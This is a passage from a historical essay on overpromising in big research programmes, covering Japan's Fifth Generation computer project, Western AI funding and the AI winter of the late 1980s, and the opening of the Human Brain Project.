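Brawley regrets that nobody presented the programme in 1971 as a long-term investment, but he says that if people had known it would take 40, 50 or 60 years, "they wouldn't have gone for it". This is the Hiding Hand argument applied to medicine, and it may be too pessimistic. Congress had already raised NCI's budget by about $50 million for 1971, before the Act existed, and Nixon got his extra $100 million while telling the country to be patient. But the Congress that voted the first increase had just declared that cancer would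 be conquered by 1976, so nobody can know how much it would have paid without that promise.

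## Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1979 to 1995

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project was a Japanese government programme to build computers that could reason with stored knowledge. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) paid for it, and a new Tokyo institute, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), carried out the research from 1982. MITI's planners set a deadline and a measurable goal, both of which the US National Cancer Act had lacked. The project was to produce a working prototype in ten years, with a specified speed and number of processors.

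The project's name comes from the habit of sorting computers by their components. Vacuum tubes made the first generation, transistors the second and integrated circuits the third, and by 1980 engineers were expecting a fourth with much denser chips. MITI wanted to go further and change how computers work. Planning started in 1979 under the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body. Koichi Furukawa, a deputy director of ICOT's research centre, described well over a hundred committee meetings in three years (Kahaner, 1993, *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*). He wrote that Japanese computers had by then caught up with the best foreign ones, so officials were discussing a move to riskier, original research that would benefit other countries too. National pride also mattered. Shapiro (1992), an Israeli specialist who had first reported on the project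 ten years earlier, expected the project to answer the charge that Japan only exploited knowledge from abroad.

### Programs made of logical statements

In most programming languages, a program is a list of instructions. In logic programming it is a set of statements, and the computer runs it by drawing inferences from them. ICOT began with Prolog, a logic programming language from Europe, in which three lines can make a complete program:

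```
parent(anna, ben).
parent(ben, carla).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines record that Anna is a parent of Ben and that Ben is a parent of Carla. The last line is a rule: X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. A user can look up Anna's grandchildren by typing `grandparent(anna, Who)`. The computer applies the rule, finds that Anna's child is Ben and Ben's child is Carla, and returns "carla". The programmer did not specify these steps, and the same three lines can also be used to find Carla's grandparents.

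Answering the question takes three logical inferences, one to apply the rule and two to look up the facts. Engineers measured the speed of these machines in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. A computer at 100 million LIPS could answer about 33 million such questions every second.

A useful store of knowledge might contain many thousands of rules, and an ordinary computer has to try them one after another. ICOT therefore designed parallel inference machines, which divide the work among hundreds of processors. Prolog suited these machines badly because it tries rules in a fixed order and goes back when a choice fails, so the processors would keep having to undo one another's work. Kazunori Ueda, an ICOT researcher, designed a simpler language that became the core of ICOT's own language, KL1. A processor running KL1 picks one applicable rule and never goes back to try the others.

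This made parallel work much easier, but KL1 programmers had to write searches that Prolog does automatically. If Anna also had a childless daughter, Prolog might check the daughter first, fail, and then go back and check Ben. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, conceded that KL1 was not a pure logical language but thought it the best compromise then possible.

ICOT also wrote an operating system, PIMOS, to distribute work and data among the processors. Most operating systems keep track of a machine whose state constantly changes, and many computer scientists thought logic programming was unsuitable for that. ICOT responded to these doubts with PIMOS, which it wrote in about 133,000 lines of KL1.

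### Stages, staff and cost

MITI negotiated the budget with the finance ministry every year. Furukawa gives these totals:

| Stage | Fiscal years | Aim | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | Basic technologies | ¥8 billion |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | Small and medium subsystems | ¥22 billion |
| Final | 1989–91 | Complete prototype | ¥21 billion |
| Extension | 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | ¥3.6 billion |

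Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the project's total cost at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million at 130 yen to the dollar. A June 1992 *New York Times* story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, gives $400 million, which is probably the same sum rounded down. Both dollar figures are a little misleading because the yen roughly doubled in value against the dollar during the project. Converting each stage at the exchange rates of its own years gives about $350 million. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, gives $500 million, but he cites a 1981 planning report, so this is presumably what the planners hoped for rather than what MITI spent.

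ICOT had about 40 research staff at first and later around 100. Most were young engineers on loan from the computer manufacturers for three years.

### The 1981 report

JIPDEC (1982) published an English summary of the planning committee's conclusions. The committee, under Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo, expected fifth-generation computers to be in wide use in the 1990s. People would speak to them in everyday language and show them pictures and documents. The machines would learn, translate between languages and write their own programs from descriptions in ordinary words. The committee also expected them to help save energy, look after an ageing population and raise productivity in farming, fishing and public services.

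The committee wrote that the machines' intelligence would improve until it would "approach that of a human being". *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (Gaines, 1984) quotes a stronger version from the conference proceedings, which uses "match" instead of "approach".

MITI presented the plan at an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981, where speakers on the closing panel were friendly but had doubts. P. J. Riganati of the US National Bureau of Standards had heard many people call the project too broad, and suggested that the planners publish a list of what it was not. He expected significant failures as well as successes. Norbert Szyperski, who headed a German computing research institute, called the name "a very good marketing idea". I. Toda, an engineer at Japan's national telephone company, warned that it was extremely difficult to design a general-purpose machine in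 a field with so little experience behind it, and recommended starting with systems for particular uses. He also thought that turning the research into products would take more than ten times the effort of the research itself.

Much of the report lists what society would require of computers in the 1990s, which is weaker than an undertaking to build them. But the committee also said when it expected people to be using them, and the evidence at the time gave little support to that date. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer had achieved this by 1981, and the Pentagon's research agency, the main American funder of AI, had lost patience and cut its grants. When the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum reviewed the new Japanese ambitions in 1983, he remarked that American AI researchers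 had described nearly the same things as close to realisation 25 years before. Judged against this evidence, the 1981 report overpromised, although the committee was promising a future for computing in general more than the output of one institute.

### The working plan

The same committee also set a much narrower goal. By Furukawa's account, the project was to deliver a prototype with a thousand processors, running at 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS), and the software for it. This goal did not require a machine that people could talk to.

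The narrow plan existed while the project was still new. Gaines reported in 1984 that ICOT's immediate task was to build tools, starting with a machine for one-at-a-time inference at 30,000 LIPS, and that a later parallel machine should eventually reach 1 billion. His report is useful because Furukawa was writing in 1993, and people may describe a failed project's original goals as more modest than they were. Still, far fewer people had heard of the narrow plan than of the project's broader goals. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, recalled that the plan as first described was "rather broad and fuzzy". He added that people took some time to understand that Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's research director, really had in mind logic programming as the link between parallel machines and programs that use knowledge.

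The project soon stopped giving priority to speech and conversation. The contents list of the 1981 proceedings, Moto-oka's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, includes a research plan for an "intelligent man-machine interface" alongside those for logic programming. In 1986 Gaines wrote in *Sixth Generation Computing* that ICOT's activities involved no direct research on AI or human-computer interaction. He was relying on a 1984 status report, and his claim is too sweeping, at least for the project as a whole. Furukawa's summary of the results includes a system for understanding written language and work on automated theorem proving and several kinds of reasoning, all of which count as AI. But Furukawa lists nothing on speech or images among the main achievements, so Gaines was largely right about the features that had attracted the most attention in 1981.

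### Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning

The best-known description of the project in the United States came from two Americans. One was Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had pioneered expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from specialists in a subject such as medicine or chemistry. He gave an invited lecture at the Tokyo conference and, according to Garvey, used it to praise the project and call for more international collaboration. When he returned, he toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project.

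In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*. They argued that knowledge was replacing material resources as the source of national wealth, and that Japan, which had few natural resources, had to dominate the computer industry and build a "knowledge industry" on top of it. They saw the Fifth Generation project as Japan's attempt to do this and become the world's leading industrial power. They warned that the United States would be left as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society" unless it started a large national project of its own, which they also called essential to its defence.

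Garvey explains that AI researchers could no longer raise money with promises, because their forecasts of the 1950s had failed and funders did not believe new ones. Feigenbaum instead used the threat that another country would succeed. A threat of this kind still depends on the old promise, since nobody needs to fear Japanese thinking machines unless thinking machines are possible. But a sceptical official now has to decide whether the country can risk being wrong, rather than whether the researchers can deliver.

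In 2007 an interviewer asked Feigenbaum whether his book had helped to start the Pentagon's large computing programme of the 1980s. He replied that it had "a huge influence" and had won over congressional staff. He was judging his own book 24 years after it was published, so he may have overrated its importance. Still, several of the foreign scientists who assessed the Japanese project in 1992 agreed that fear of it had prompted new programmes in the United States and Europe.

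Garvey is less convincing when he says the project was no threat because it included no plans for commercial products. The 1981 documents show considerable commercial ambition. The committee said the project would help Japan meet international competition, give it a leading role in computer technology worldwide and provide "bargaining power". It described information as a possible new resource comparable to food and energy, both of which Japan was short of. Feigenbaum and McCorduck made a very similar argument about natural resources. Creative Computing (1984), an American magazine, quoted the passage on bargaining power and concluded that success would give Japan leverage over all kinds of industries. Gaines also suspected a commercial logic. He argued that chip makers would soon produce more than professional customers could buy, and that they could sell the surplus to the public only if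 computers became easy enough for anyone to use.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck described ambitions that were in the Japanese documents, but they left out most of what would have calmed their readers, including passages in the same documents on basic research, openness and a duty to contribute to other countries. Gaines complained that much of the press coverage also confused the Fifth Generation project with a separate eight-year project, also funded by MITI, to build a very fast machine for numerical calculation in direct competition with American supercomputers.

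His later remark about AI research also counts against the book. If ICOT spent its early years on processors and programming tools, it was not building the thinking machines that Americans feared. Feigenbaum and McCorduck could hardly have known this in 1983, when the institute was a year old, but they had reason to know how uncertain the technology was. AI's earlier failures had taken place in their own country, and McCorduck had written a history of the field.

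### What ICOT built

By 1992 ICOT had five models of parallel inference machine. IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists 512 processors for the PIM/p and 256 for the PIM/m. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* puts the total at about 1,000, so ICOT reached the planned 1,000 processors only by counting several machines together.

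The best account of the speed achieved is Feigenbaum and Shrobe's *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993), which reports a measured 150 million logical inferences per second. This was near the bottom of the planned range, but 5,000 times the speed planned for ICOT's first machine. Feigenbaum and Shrobe also thought KL1 was an excellent system for programming parallel computers.

ICOT stated that its parallel programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor, and Bibel saw cases in which speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors. These results were hard to achieve because the programs divided up irregularly and no one could plan which processors would be busy. The baseline was one of ICOT's own processors, however, so the speedups show that the work could be shared efficiently but not whether a customer would have done better with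 a commercial computer.

The institute tested the machines on circuit design, legal reasoning, genetic data, theorem proving and language. These applications all remained demonstrations, and nobody outside the institute used them regularly.

| Expectation | Who raised it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that converse, translate and learn, in wide use in the 1990s | The 1981 committee | Not achieved; a few demonstrations with written language |
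| A prototype with 1,000 processors at 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | The 1981 committee, as ICOT's working goal | About 1,000 processors across several machines; 150 million LIPS |
| A full set of software written in logic | ICOT | KL1, PIMOS and a database system, all working |
| Japanese dominance of a world knowledge industry | Feigenbaum and McCorduck | Did not happen |

### Why the manufacturers lost interest

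The companies that owned ICOT and lent it their engineers did not turn the results into products. Feigenbaum and his co-author concluded that this was because customers never saw a stream of applications they could use, and because the whole project depended on a style of programming outside the mainstream.

In 1992 MITI decided to give ICOT's software away to anyone who wanted it, but most of it would run only on ICOT's own inference machines. A version for Unix, the operating system on many research computers, was good enough for learning KL1 but too slow and limited for large programs. The 1981 committee had foreseen the opposite problem, that new machines might not run existing software, and had said it would prefer machines flexible enough to do so.

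Meanwhile, ordinary processors were improving quickly. Furukawa estimated that the number of gates on a chip quadrupled every three years. If processor speed grows at about that rate, a special machine that takes three years to design and build must be four times as fast as the ordinary processors on sale at the start just to match those on sale at the end. It then falls behind unless its makers immediately start on a new one. Manufacturers of general-purpose chips could spread the cost of each new design over a huge number of sales, but ICOT could not.

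In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, Stevens (1992) concluded that special hardware gave programs of this kind no performance advantage over general-purpose hardware, and that the new systems were not so much easier to use that people would switch to them immediately. Stevens worked at Argonne, an American national laboratory that had collaborated with ICOT for years. Bibel still believed that special machines would win in the end, but he accepted that, for the time being, general-purpose computers were improving fast enough to easily make up for their lack of specialisation.

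### The verdicts of 1992

On 5 June 1992 the *New York Times* reported that the project was "fizzling to a close", having missed many of its ambitious goals and failed to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The *Times* said the technical path had seemed wise in 1982, before the industry moved in another direction, and that Japan's famous persistence had become a weakness. It did not accuse anyone of making false promises, and it credited the project with training hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands.

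Fuchi replied that critics had called the project too reckless ten years earlier and were now complaining "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals". His charge of inconsistency is fair only if the same people made both criticisms. Even then, someone who thought the goals reckless in 1982 could reasonably point out in 1992 that ICOT had missed them.

Two days before the story appeared, ten foreign scientists had assessed the project at a workshop in Tokyo, nearly all of them favourably. They were not neutral, since ICOT explained in its *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) that it had invited overseas researchers who had cooperated with the project and encouraged it. Fuchi chaired the closed meeting. Shapiro, one of the speakers, admitted that he agreed with the "Logic Programming Mafia" that wanted the ministry to keep ICOT open, but he described the meeting as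 the group's "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present.

These friends' criticisms are therefore more informative than their praise. According to Shapiro, most speakers thought the software would matter more than the hardware in the long run, and some called the heavy investment in hardware a mistake. Shapiro had hoped that by 1992 logic programming would have proved its superiority beyond doubt. But ICOT's applications had shown only that it was practical, partly because ICOT had developed them in an artificial setting instead of leaving them to people who needed them. Warren thought MITI had forced basic research into a framework meant for industrial development, with fixed phases and hardware deadlines that made it hard to change direction.

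Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, explained that the verdict on the project depends heavily on the standard used. An accountant would count how many of the 1981 report's targets were met. Bibel thought this nearly meaningless for basic research, although he felt that the project had reached its core milestones. A journalist would compare the results with public expectations, which Bibel did not consider a technical reviewer's job. An economist would have to call the project a total failure for now, because its economic impact was "probably close to zero". Bibel preferred to compare the world with one in which the project had never existed, and by that standard he judged it an outstanding success.

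His method is a reasonable way to decide whether the research was worth doing, but it is much less useful for judging the effect on a field's credibility, because funders and the public remember what they were told. Bibel explained the bad press by saying that the 1981 report had included a vision of the future "for political reasons" and that the public mistook it for the project's final targets. But the committee had written that it expected the machines to be in wide use in the 1990s, so readers were right to take this as a forecast.

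Stevens blamed confusion, which the Japanese had never cleared up, over whether the Fifth Generation was basic research or a development project. A negative result still counts in basic research, but a development project fails if it leads to no product. Americans were judging the Fifth Generation by both standards, and Stevens himself was not sure which one MITI had intended. He recommended that funders and researchers settle which standard applies before a project starts.

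### Effects on researchers and research policy

The project seems to have raised the standing of the scientists who worked on it. Bibel wrote that Western computer scientists had rarely taken their Japanese colleagues seriously before and now treated them as equals. Stevens, who was doubtful about much else, agreed without qualification that the project had made Japan more visible in computer science. Their closeness to ICOT matters less here, because they belonged to the foreign community whose opinion was at issue. However, they can speak for only a small and sympathetic part of that community.

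Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, gave most credit to the way Japan had organised the work. Treleaven, a computer scientist at University College London, had lectured at the 1981 conference. He accepted that some of the speech-processing forecasts had been over-ambitious, but considered the plan the most valuable part of the project, because the Japanese had gathered the best information in the world, agreed on a view of the future and distributed it to their industry. He recalled that before 1981 European companies and universities had little contact, even within one country. Governments then copied the Japanese model of joint research at a stage before companies start competing, and Treleaven found himself working more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British firm.

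Later research on the project's organisation is more reserved. In *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997) examined whether the usual arguments for joint research applied to ICOT. They concluded that combining companies' complementary skills had probably mattered less than in earlier Japanese consortia. However, because Japanese researchers seldom changed employers, lending them to the temporary institute was an effective way to bring them together. In their view, the most important result was that knowledge spread beyond the institute.

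A year earlier, two of the three authors, Nakamura and Shibuya, had judged the project more generously. In *Japan's technology policy* (1996), they argued that critics were wrong to complain about the lack of commercial results, because making Japanese industry more competitive had never been the goal. They concluded that the project had met its primary objective of doing basic research for the benefit of the international community. This account is hard to reconcile with the passages on competition and bargaining power in the 1981 report. Nakamura and Shibuya date the project's completion to March 1995 because they include ICOT's two-year follow-on, which moved the software to ordinary computers.

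The 1997 paper ends in doubt about whether the Fifth Generation could serve as a model for later projects. By mid-1992, MITI was already starting its next long-term computing programme. Treleaven, who had read the planning documents, thought they were almost identical to the Fifth Generation plan with "logic" replaced by "neural networks" throughout.

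## AI research funding after the programmes of the 1980s

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research and belief in it fall sharply. The best-known one began in the late 1980s. A few years earlier, governments and companies in America and Europe had responded to Japan's Fifth Generation project with large computing programmes. Those programmes delivered only some of what was promised, so if broken promises damage a field, the damage is likely to be visible in AI during these years.

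### The first round of promises

In the late 1950s Simon and Newell told a meeting of American operations researchers that within ten years a computer would become chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music. They added that machines would "in a visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected that such claims were magnificent but "not scientific writing". Garvey thinks the claims helped AI win its unusually generous support from the Pentagon's research agency, now known as DARPA.

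In an interview that Garvey quotes, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec later recalled that researchers had promised the agency far too much. When the results fell short, they felt they could not promise less in their next proposal than in the first one, "so they promised more". Officials then decided to teach some of them a lesson and cut contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

Moravec's account explains how honest people could end up exaggerating, but it may overstate how much the exaggeration contributed to the cuts. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, cite testimony that DARPA's whole budget fell steadily after inflation between 1970 and 1976, so the cuts were not limited to AI. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s, because the research community kept growing. Both the cuts and the growth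 could be real, since a few favoured laboratories may have lost large contracts while the field spread to other universities.

### Four answers to Japan

The largest American programme was Strategic Computing, which DARPA ran from 1983 to 1993 at a cost of just over $1 billion. Its two founders disagreed about what to promise. Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund a broad base of research on chips, parallel computers and AI, and see what uses came out of it. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, believed that Congress and the armed forces would pay only for products.

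Cooper won, at least in the written plan, which offered something to each service. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists a robotic vehicle for the Army, battle management software for the Navy and a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force. Kahn distrusted these commitments, but Roland and Shiman doubt that the programme would have existed without them. They write that "one has to promise a lot" to get a billion dollars of new money from Congress.

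DARPA cancelled the vehicle and, after it had produced some useful components, the pilot's associate. The Navy got working software, including a planning system that completed in ninety minutes tasks that had taken its Pacific Fleet staff fifteen hours. By 1987 a speech recognition system at Carnegie Mellon University could recognise 1,000 words with 95 percent accuracy, though it took ten times as long to process speech as the speaker took to say it. Roland and Shiman conclude that speech and language research met or exceeded the goals set in 1983, and that expert systems and computer vision, which had looked the most promising, were the greatest disappointments.

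Times Higher Education's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004) reports that most people consider Strategic Computing a failure. Roland and Shiman, whom DARPA commissioned to write a history of the programme, agree that it failed to produce machine intelligence, but they think it probably spent its money as effectively as any government research programme. Congress never asked for a final accounting. DARPA withdrew its support for the history before they finished, because a new office director reasoned that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one.

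American companies responded separately in 1982 by founding the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a joint research centre in Austin, Texas. Feigenbaum and McCorduck published their warning about Japan a year later, so the book cannot have been the cause. MCC's boldest AI project was Cyc. Its leader, Doug Lenat, wanted to give a computer enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading, and estimated that writing down that knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. Communications of the ACM reports that Cyc had 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, but these figures are so large that they may describe the whole consortium. Cyc had still not reached Lenat's goal in 1994, when MCC was breaking up and the project moved to a private company.

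MCC answered to the companies that funded it, whereas Britain's Alvey programme, which began in 1983, had a formal public evaluation. *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (Ray, 1993) gives Alvey's budget as £350 million over five years, of which the government paid £200 million. The programme supported about 200 joint projects between companies and universities. Its main stated goal was to make Britain's information technology industry more competitive.

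The evaluators, who included Ray, concluded in their final report in 1991 that Alvey had met technical targets and built lasting links between industry and universities. Competitiveness was the "major disappointment". British firms lost market share during the programme, and some of the largest passed into foreign ownership. Ray argues that the government had expected more from joint research than even the Japanese had achieved. Japan's successful consortia had worked on technology close to the market, where companies could divide the tasks and keep their secrets. Alvey instead supported research years away from a product and assumed that rivals would share what they learned.

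The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, started in 1984, and Garvey puts its funding at $1.5 billion over five years. It too was much broader than AI, covering microelectronics, software engineering, automated manufacturing and computer systems for offices and homes. Ray cites an OECD assessment that companies had gained mainly know-how and more ambitious research aims, and mentions the common worry that the work was too far from the market. Although Alvey received similar verdicts, Britain paid for only five of its intended ten years and replaced it with a smaller programme, while European governments kept renewing and extending their joint research programmes.

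### How much money AI lost

DARPA's figures are the most detailed. The table compares the original plan for Strategic Computing with what the programme actually received.

| Fiscal year | Planned | Received |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68 million |
| 1986 | $150 million | $104 million |
| 1987 | $150 million | $102 million |
| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million |
| 1990 | $150 million | Under $100 million |

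The shortfall in 1986 came mainly from a law Congress had passed requiring automatic cuts to reduce the federal deficit, and had little to do with AI. President Reagan exempted military personnel and his missile defence programme, so cuts to the rest of the defence budget were deeper. Within Strategic Computing, AI projects lost about 8 percent of their funding that year, while work on new computer designs lost well over a third.

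DARPA's main computing office cut its spending on AI and robotics by about a third, from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, although funding for the agency's Strategic Computing programme as a whole peaked in 1988. Funding for expert systems rose from $3.6 million in 1986 to $5.2 million in 1988, then fell to $3 million in 1990. Because the office was moving money from AI to parallel computing, these cuts are the clearest sign that a funder had lost faith in AI in particular. But DARPA restored much of its basic AI budget for 1991.

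These figures are not adjusted for inflation and cover only DARPA. The National Science Foundation had increased its spending on computing and AI in response to Japan, so DARPA's cuts may exaggerate the national decline. Funding in the 1990s is harder to trace, because DARPA put AI into an office that also handled software and then ended Strategic Computing in 1993.

The totals for Britain and Japan are even cruder. Alvey averaged £70 million a year for all information technology, with no separate figure for AI. In Japan, ICOT's yearly budget peaked from 1989 to 1991, while DARPA was cutting AI funding. Communications of the ACM reports that AI funding and publications in South Korea also rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. The AI winter may have been largely American and British.

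*Between the Booms*, in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after a peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. The meetings of the mid-1980s had come to resemble trade shows, full of start-ups and people looking for jobs, so some of the decline was in the number of salespeople attending rather than scientists.

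Universities changed much less. The magazine's columnist found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left the field in large numbers. In 1991 the main American computing societies included AI and robotics among the ten subject areas that every computer science student should cover. But grants became harder to win, which reduced the openings for graduate students and young researchers.

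### Why support fell

At a conference panel in 1984, before the AI winter, the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott warned that excessive expectations would "eventually result in disaster". In his worst case, within five years Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles did not work, the Fifth Generation and every start-up would fail, and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. He thought this unlikely, but much of it came true.

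The order of events, however, weakens the case against the government programmes. Alvey's evaluators reported in 1991, and the press declared the Fifth Generation a disappointment in 1992. By then conference attendance had been falling for years and DARPA had made its deepest cuts to AI. Of the programmes that had made large public promises about AI, only Strategic Computing had disappointed early enough to have contributed to this decline, when DARPA gave up on the programme's robotic vehicle at the end of 1987.

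There is some direct evidence that DARPA held the field's record against it. In November 1987 two of the agency's AI managers asked Raj Reddy, the president of the American AI association, for urgent help. Their superiors were asking about AI as a whole rather than about one late vehicle: what the field had accomplished, how to measure its progress and how anyone could tell whether it was succeeding.

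DARPA itself suffered few consequences for the promises it had made to Congress. It stopped talking about machine intelligence and turned to high-performance computing, meaning very fast machines for numerical calculation. Politicians were still willing to believe promises about this different kind of computing, and for 1992 the White House asked Congress for $638 million for the work across several agencies.

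Meanwhile, the commercial market for expert systems was failing for separate reasons. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in these systems at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. The most famous example was XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out the parts needed for each customer's computer. The company said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But businesses that bought expert systems to replace scarce experts found that they had to hire other specialists to maintain the software. By 1989 Digital needed 59 technical staff for this work, and few other companies could afford that.

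Many suppliers also sold the wrong product. They offered "shells", programs that could reason with rules but contained none, when most of the cost lay in collecting the rules. Other companies sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed to run the main programming language of AI research. Cheaper general-purpose workstations overtook them, just as ordinary processors overtook ICOT's inference machines in Japan.

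The market collapse explains the loss of start-ups and the fall in conference attendance better than anything DARPA did. It is less obvious why it would have affected government grants, but the two were connected, since Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two of the leading expert-system companies, were also Strategic Computing contractors. Hype from start-ups doesn't always end in collapse. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, went on sale at about the same time, also after bold claims and university prototypes. They made Oracle rich and worked well enough to become standard in business.

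Jacob Schwartz, a New York University mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987, is probably the most obvious person to blame. Schwartz thought a funder should behave like a surfer waiting for a good wave, and that DARPA had been behaving like a swimmer fighting the current. He compared the pursuit of AI to rowing to the Moon, which no number of rowers could achieve. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon showed him measurements of three years' progress, he told them he saw no improvement because he "didn't see any new ideas".

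Schwartz's opinions clearly mattered. While his predecessor, Saul Amarel, had steadily increased spending on expert systems, Schwartz moved money towards parallel computers, which he had worked on himself. Craig Fields, a senior DARPA official, pressed him to cut AI even further. But Schwartz took office more than a year after conference attendance had peaked, and he had no control over what companies bought. The change of leadership explains little beyond the timing and depth of DARPA's cuts.

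Schwartz cut expert systems because he believed the existing methods could not be scaled up to harder problems, and the evidence supported that belief. He gave more money to speech recognition, which was making measurable progress, and to Carnegie Mellon's experimental vehicle. He also started to fund neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by people.

Senator described expert systems as brittle because they gave unreliable answers as soon as a problem went beyond their rules. They also could not learn and handled uncertain information badly. DARPA's contractors never managed to combine the various reasoning techniques into one general-purpose shell. Vision researchers had no reliable way to turn camera data into a picture of the road, so a faster computer would not have saved the robotic vehicle.

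Methods with these limits could still be valuable, and their results look like failures mainly to people who expected a machine as capable as a human expert. A logistics program from Strategic Computing is said to have helped the American military enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay all of the programme's spending on AI. Rule-based processing later became a standard feature of commercial databases.

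Technical limits therefore seem to best explain why the products and projects fell short, while inflated expectations seem to best explain why funders and investors reacted so strongly. However, start-ups and prominent researchers did at least as much as the government programmes to create those expectations. Feigenbaum founded three companies and also campaigned for public money.

### Work under other names

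McDermott's worst case had also included researchers hurriedly renaming their projects, and many of them did. Senator writes that in an AI winter, researchers avoid the term "AI" in proposals and use synonyms such as "machine intelligence" and "automated cognition", or related terms such as "decision support". He doesn't say how many proposals did this, but there are signs of renaming elsewhere. Some companies that had built expert systems kept their development groups under different names, and in the 1990s the software industry sold much the same idea under the name "business logic". DARPA's plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing moved machine intelligence from its own level in the programme to the heading "software".

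The old labels "expert" and "knowledge" lasted longest where the systems were in use. Senator counted words in paper titles at an annual conference on working applications of AI. The two words appeared in as many as 11 of 16 titles in 1993, but in at most 5 of 18 by 1996.

Some of the research that flourished in these years was never called AI. IBM did not regard its speech recognition research as AI, even in the 1980s. Neural network researchers usually described their field as machine learning or pattern recognition, partly because leading AI researchers had dismissed their approach and the standard textbooks left it out. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to help choose its papers, and few were interested. Counting only the grants and papers labelled "AI" therefore exaggerates how much research stopped.

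Renaming is still some of the best evidence of lost credibility because it suggests that researchers expected reviewers to hold AI's past against new proposals, though it is weaker evidence than a record of reviewers actually doing so.

### Real World Computing

MITI followed the Fifth Generation with another ten-year computing programme, Real World Computing, whose plans Treleaven had found familiar. Its aim was a flexible system that could process information intuitively, much as people do. This was almost as ambitious as the 1981 vision, but MITI attached far fewer commitments to it. The programme's executive director, Hajime Irisawa, described the research as "very basic" and did not intend to build even a prototype. Ray expected the ministry to pay about 90 percent of the cost. Researchers would try several approaches and choose among them halfway through, whereas ICOT had committed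 to logic programming from the start.

It was hard to say what would count as success for Real World Computing, although nobody could accuse it of missing a target for processors or speed. Nakamura (2002), in *Effectiveness of Japan's government sponsored research project*, found that its contribution over the first six years, measured by other researchers' citations of its papers, was substantial compared with the Fifth Generation's. Participating companies also seemed to obtain more patents, although active companies might have done so anyway.

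Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, allowed for that possibility in a much larger study of government-sponsored projects. They found that companies that frequently took part spent more on research and got more out of it. This is good evidence for MITI's general method, though it doesn't show that Real World Computing was worth the money.

AI as a whole recovered through neural networks, which won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012 and set off a new rush of investment. Attendance at large AI conferences almost quadrupled between 2011 and 2019, according to AI Impacts.

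## The Human Brain Project, 2009 to 2015: the promise and the revolt

The European Union funded the Human Brain Project, a research programme, from October 2013 to September 2023. Its founder, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), had promised in 2009 to simulate a human brain in a computer within ten years. Hundreds of scientists protested against the project during its first year. The ten years had not yet passed, so their protest, unlike the press verdicts on the War on Cancer and the Fifth Generation, cannot have been a reaction to a missed deadline.

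### What it takes to simulate a brain

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its electrical signals. They communicate at roughly 100 trillion junctions called synapses. Many models of the brain treat large groups of neurons as single units, but Markram wanted his to represent neurons individually.

Markram's *A brain in a supercomputer* (2009) explained the method to a general audience. Researchers take a small piece of brain tissue and record which types of neuron it contains, how many of each there are, where they lie and which types connect to each other. They then build three-dimensional digital neurons, pack them together and find where the branches cross, because synapses can form there. Finally, they give each neuron equations for its electrical activity and run the circuit on a supercomputer.

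Markram said that a handful of equations would be enough. The numbers that go into them, such as the strength of each synapse, are harder to find. Nobody can measure all of these in one animal, so modellers combine data from many animals and estimate the rest. Nautilus' *The Big Problem with Big Science Ventures* quotes a researcher's warning that the result would be "as complex as the biological system, but wrong".

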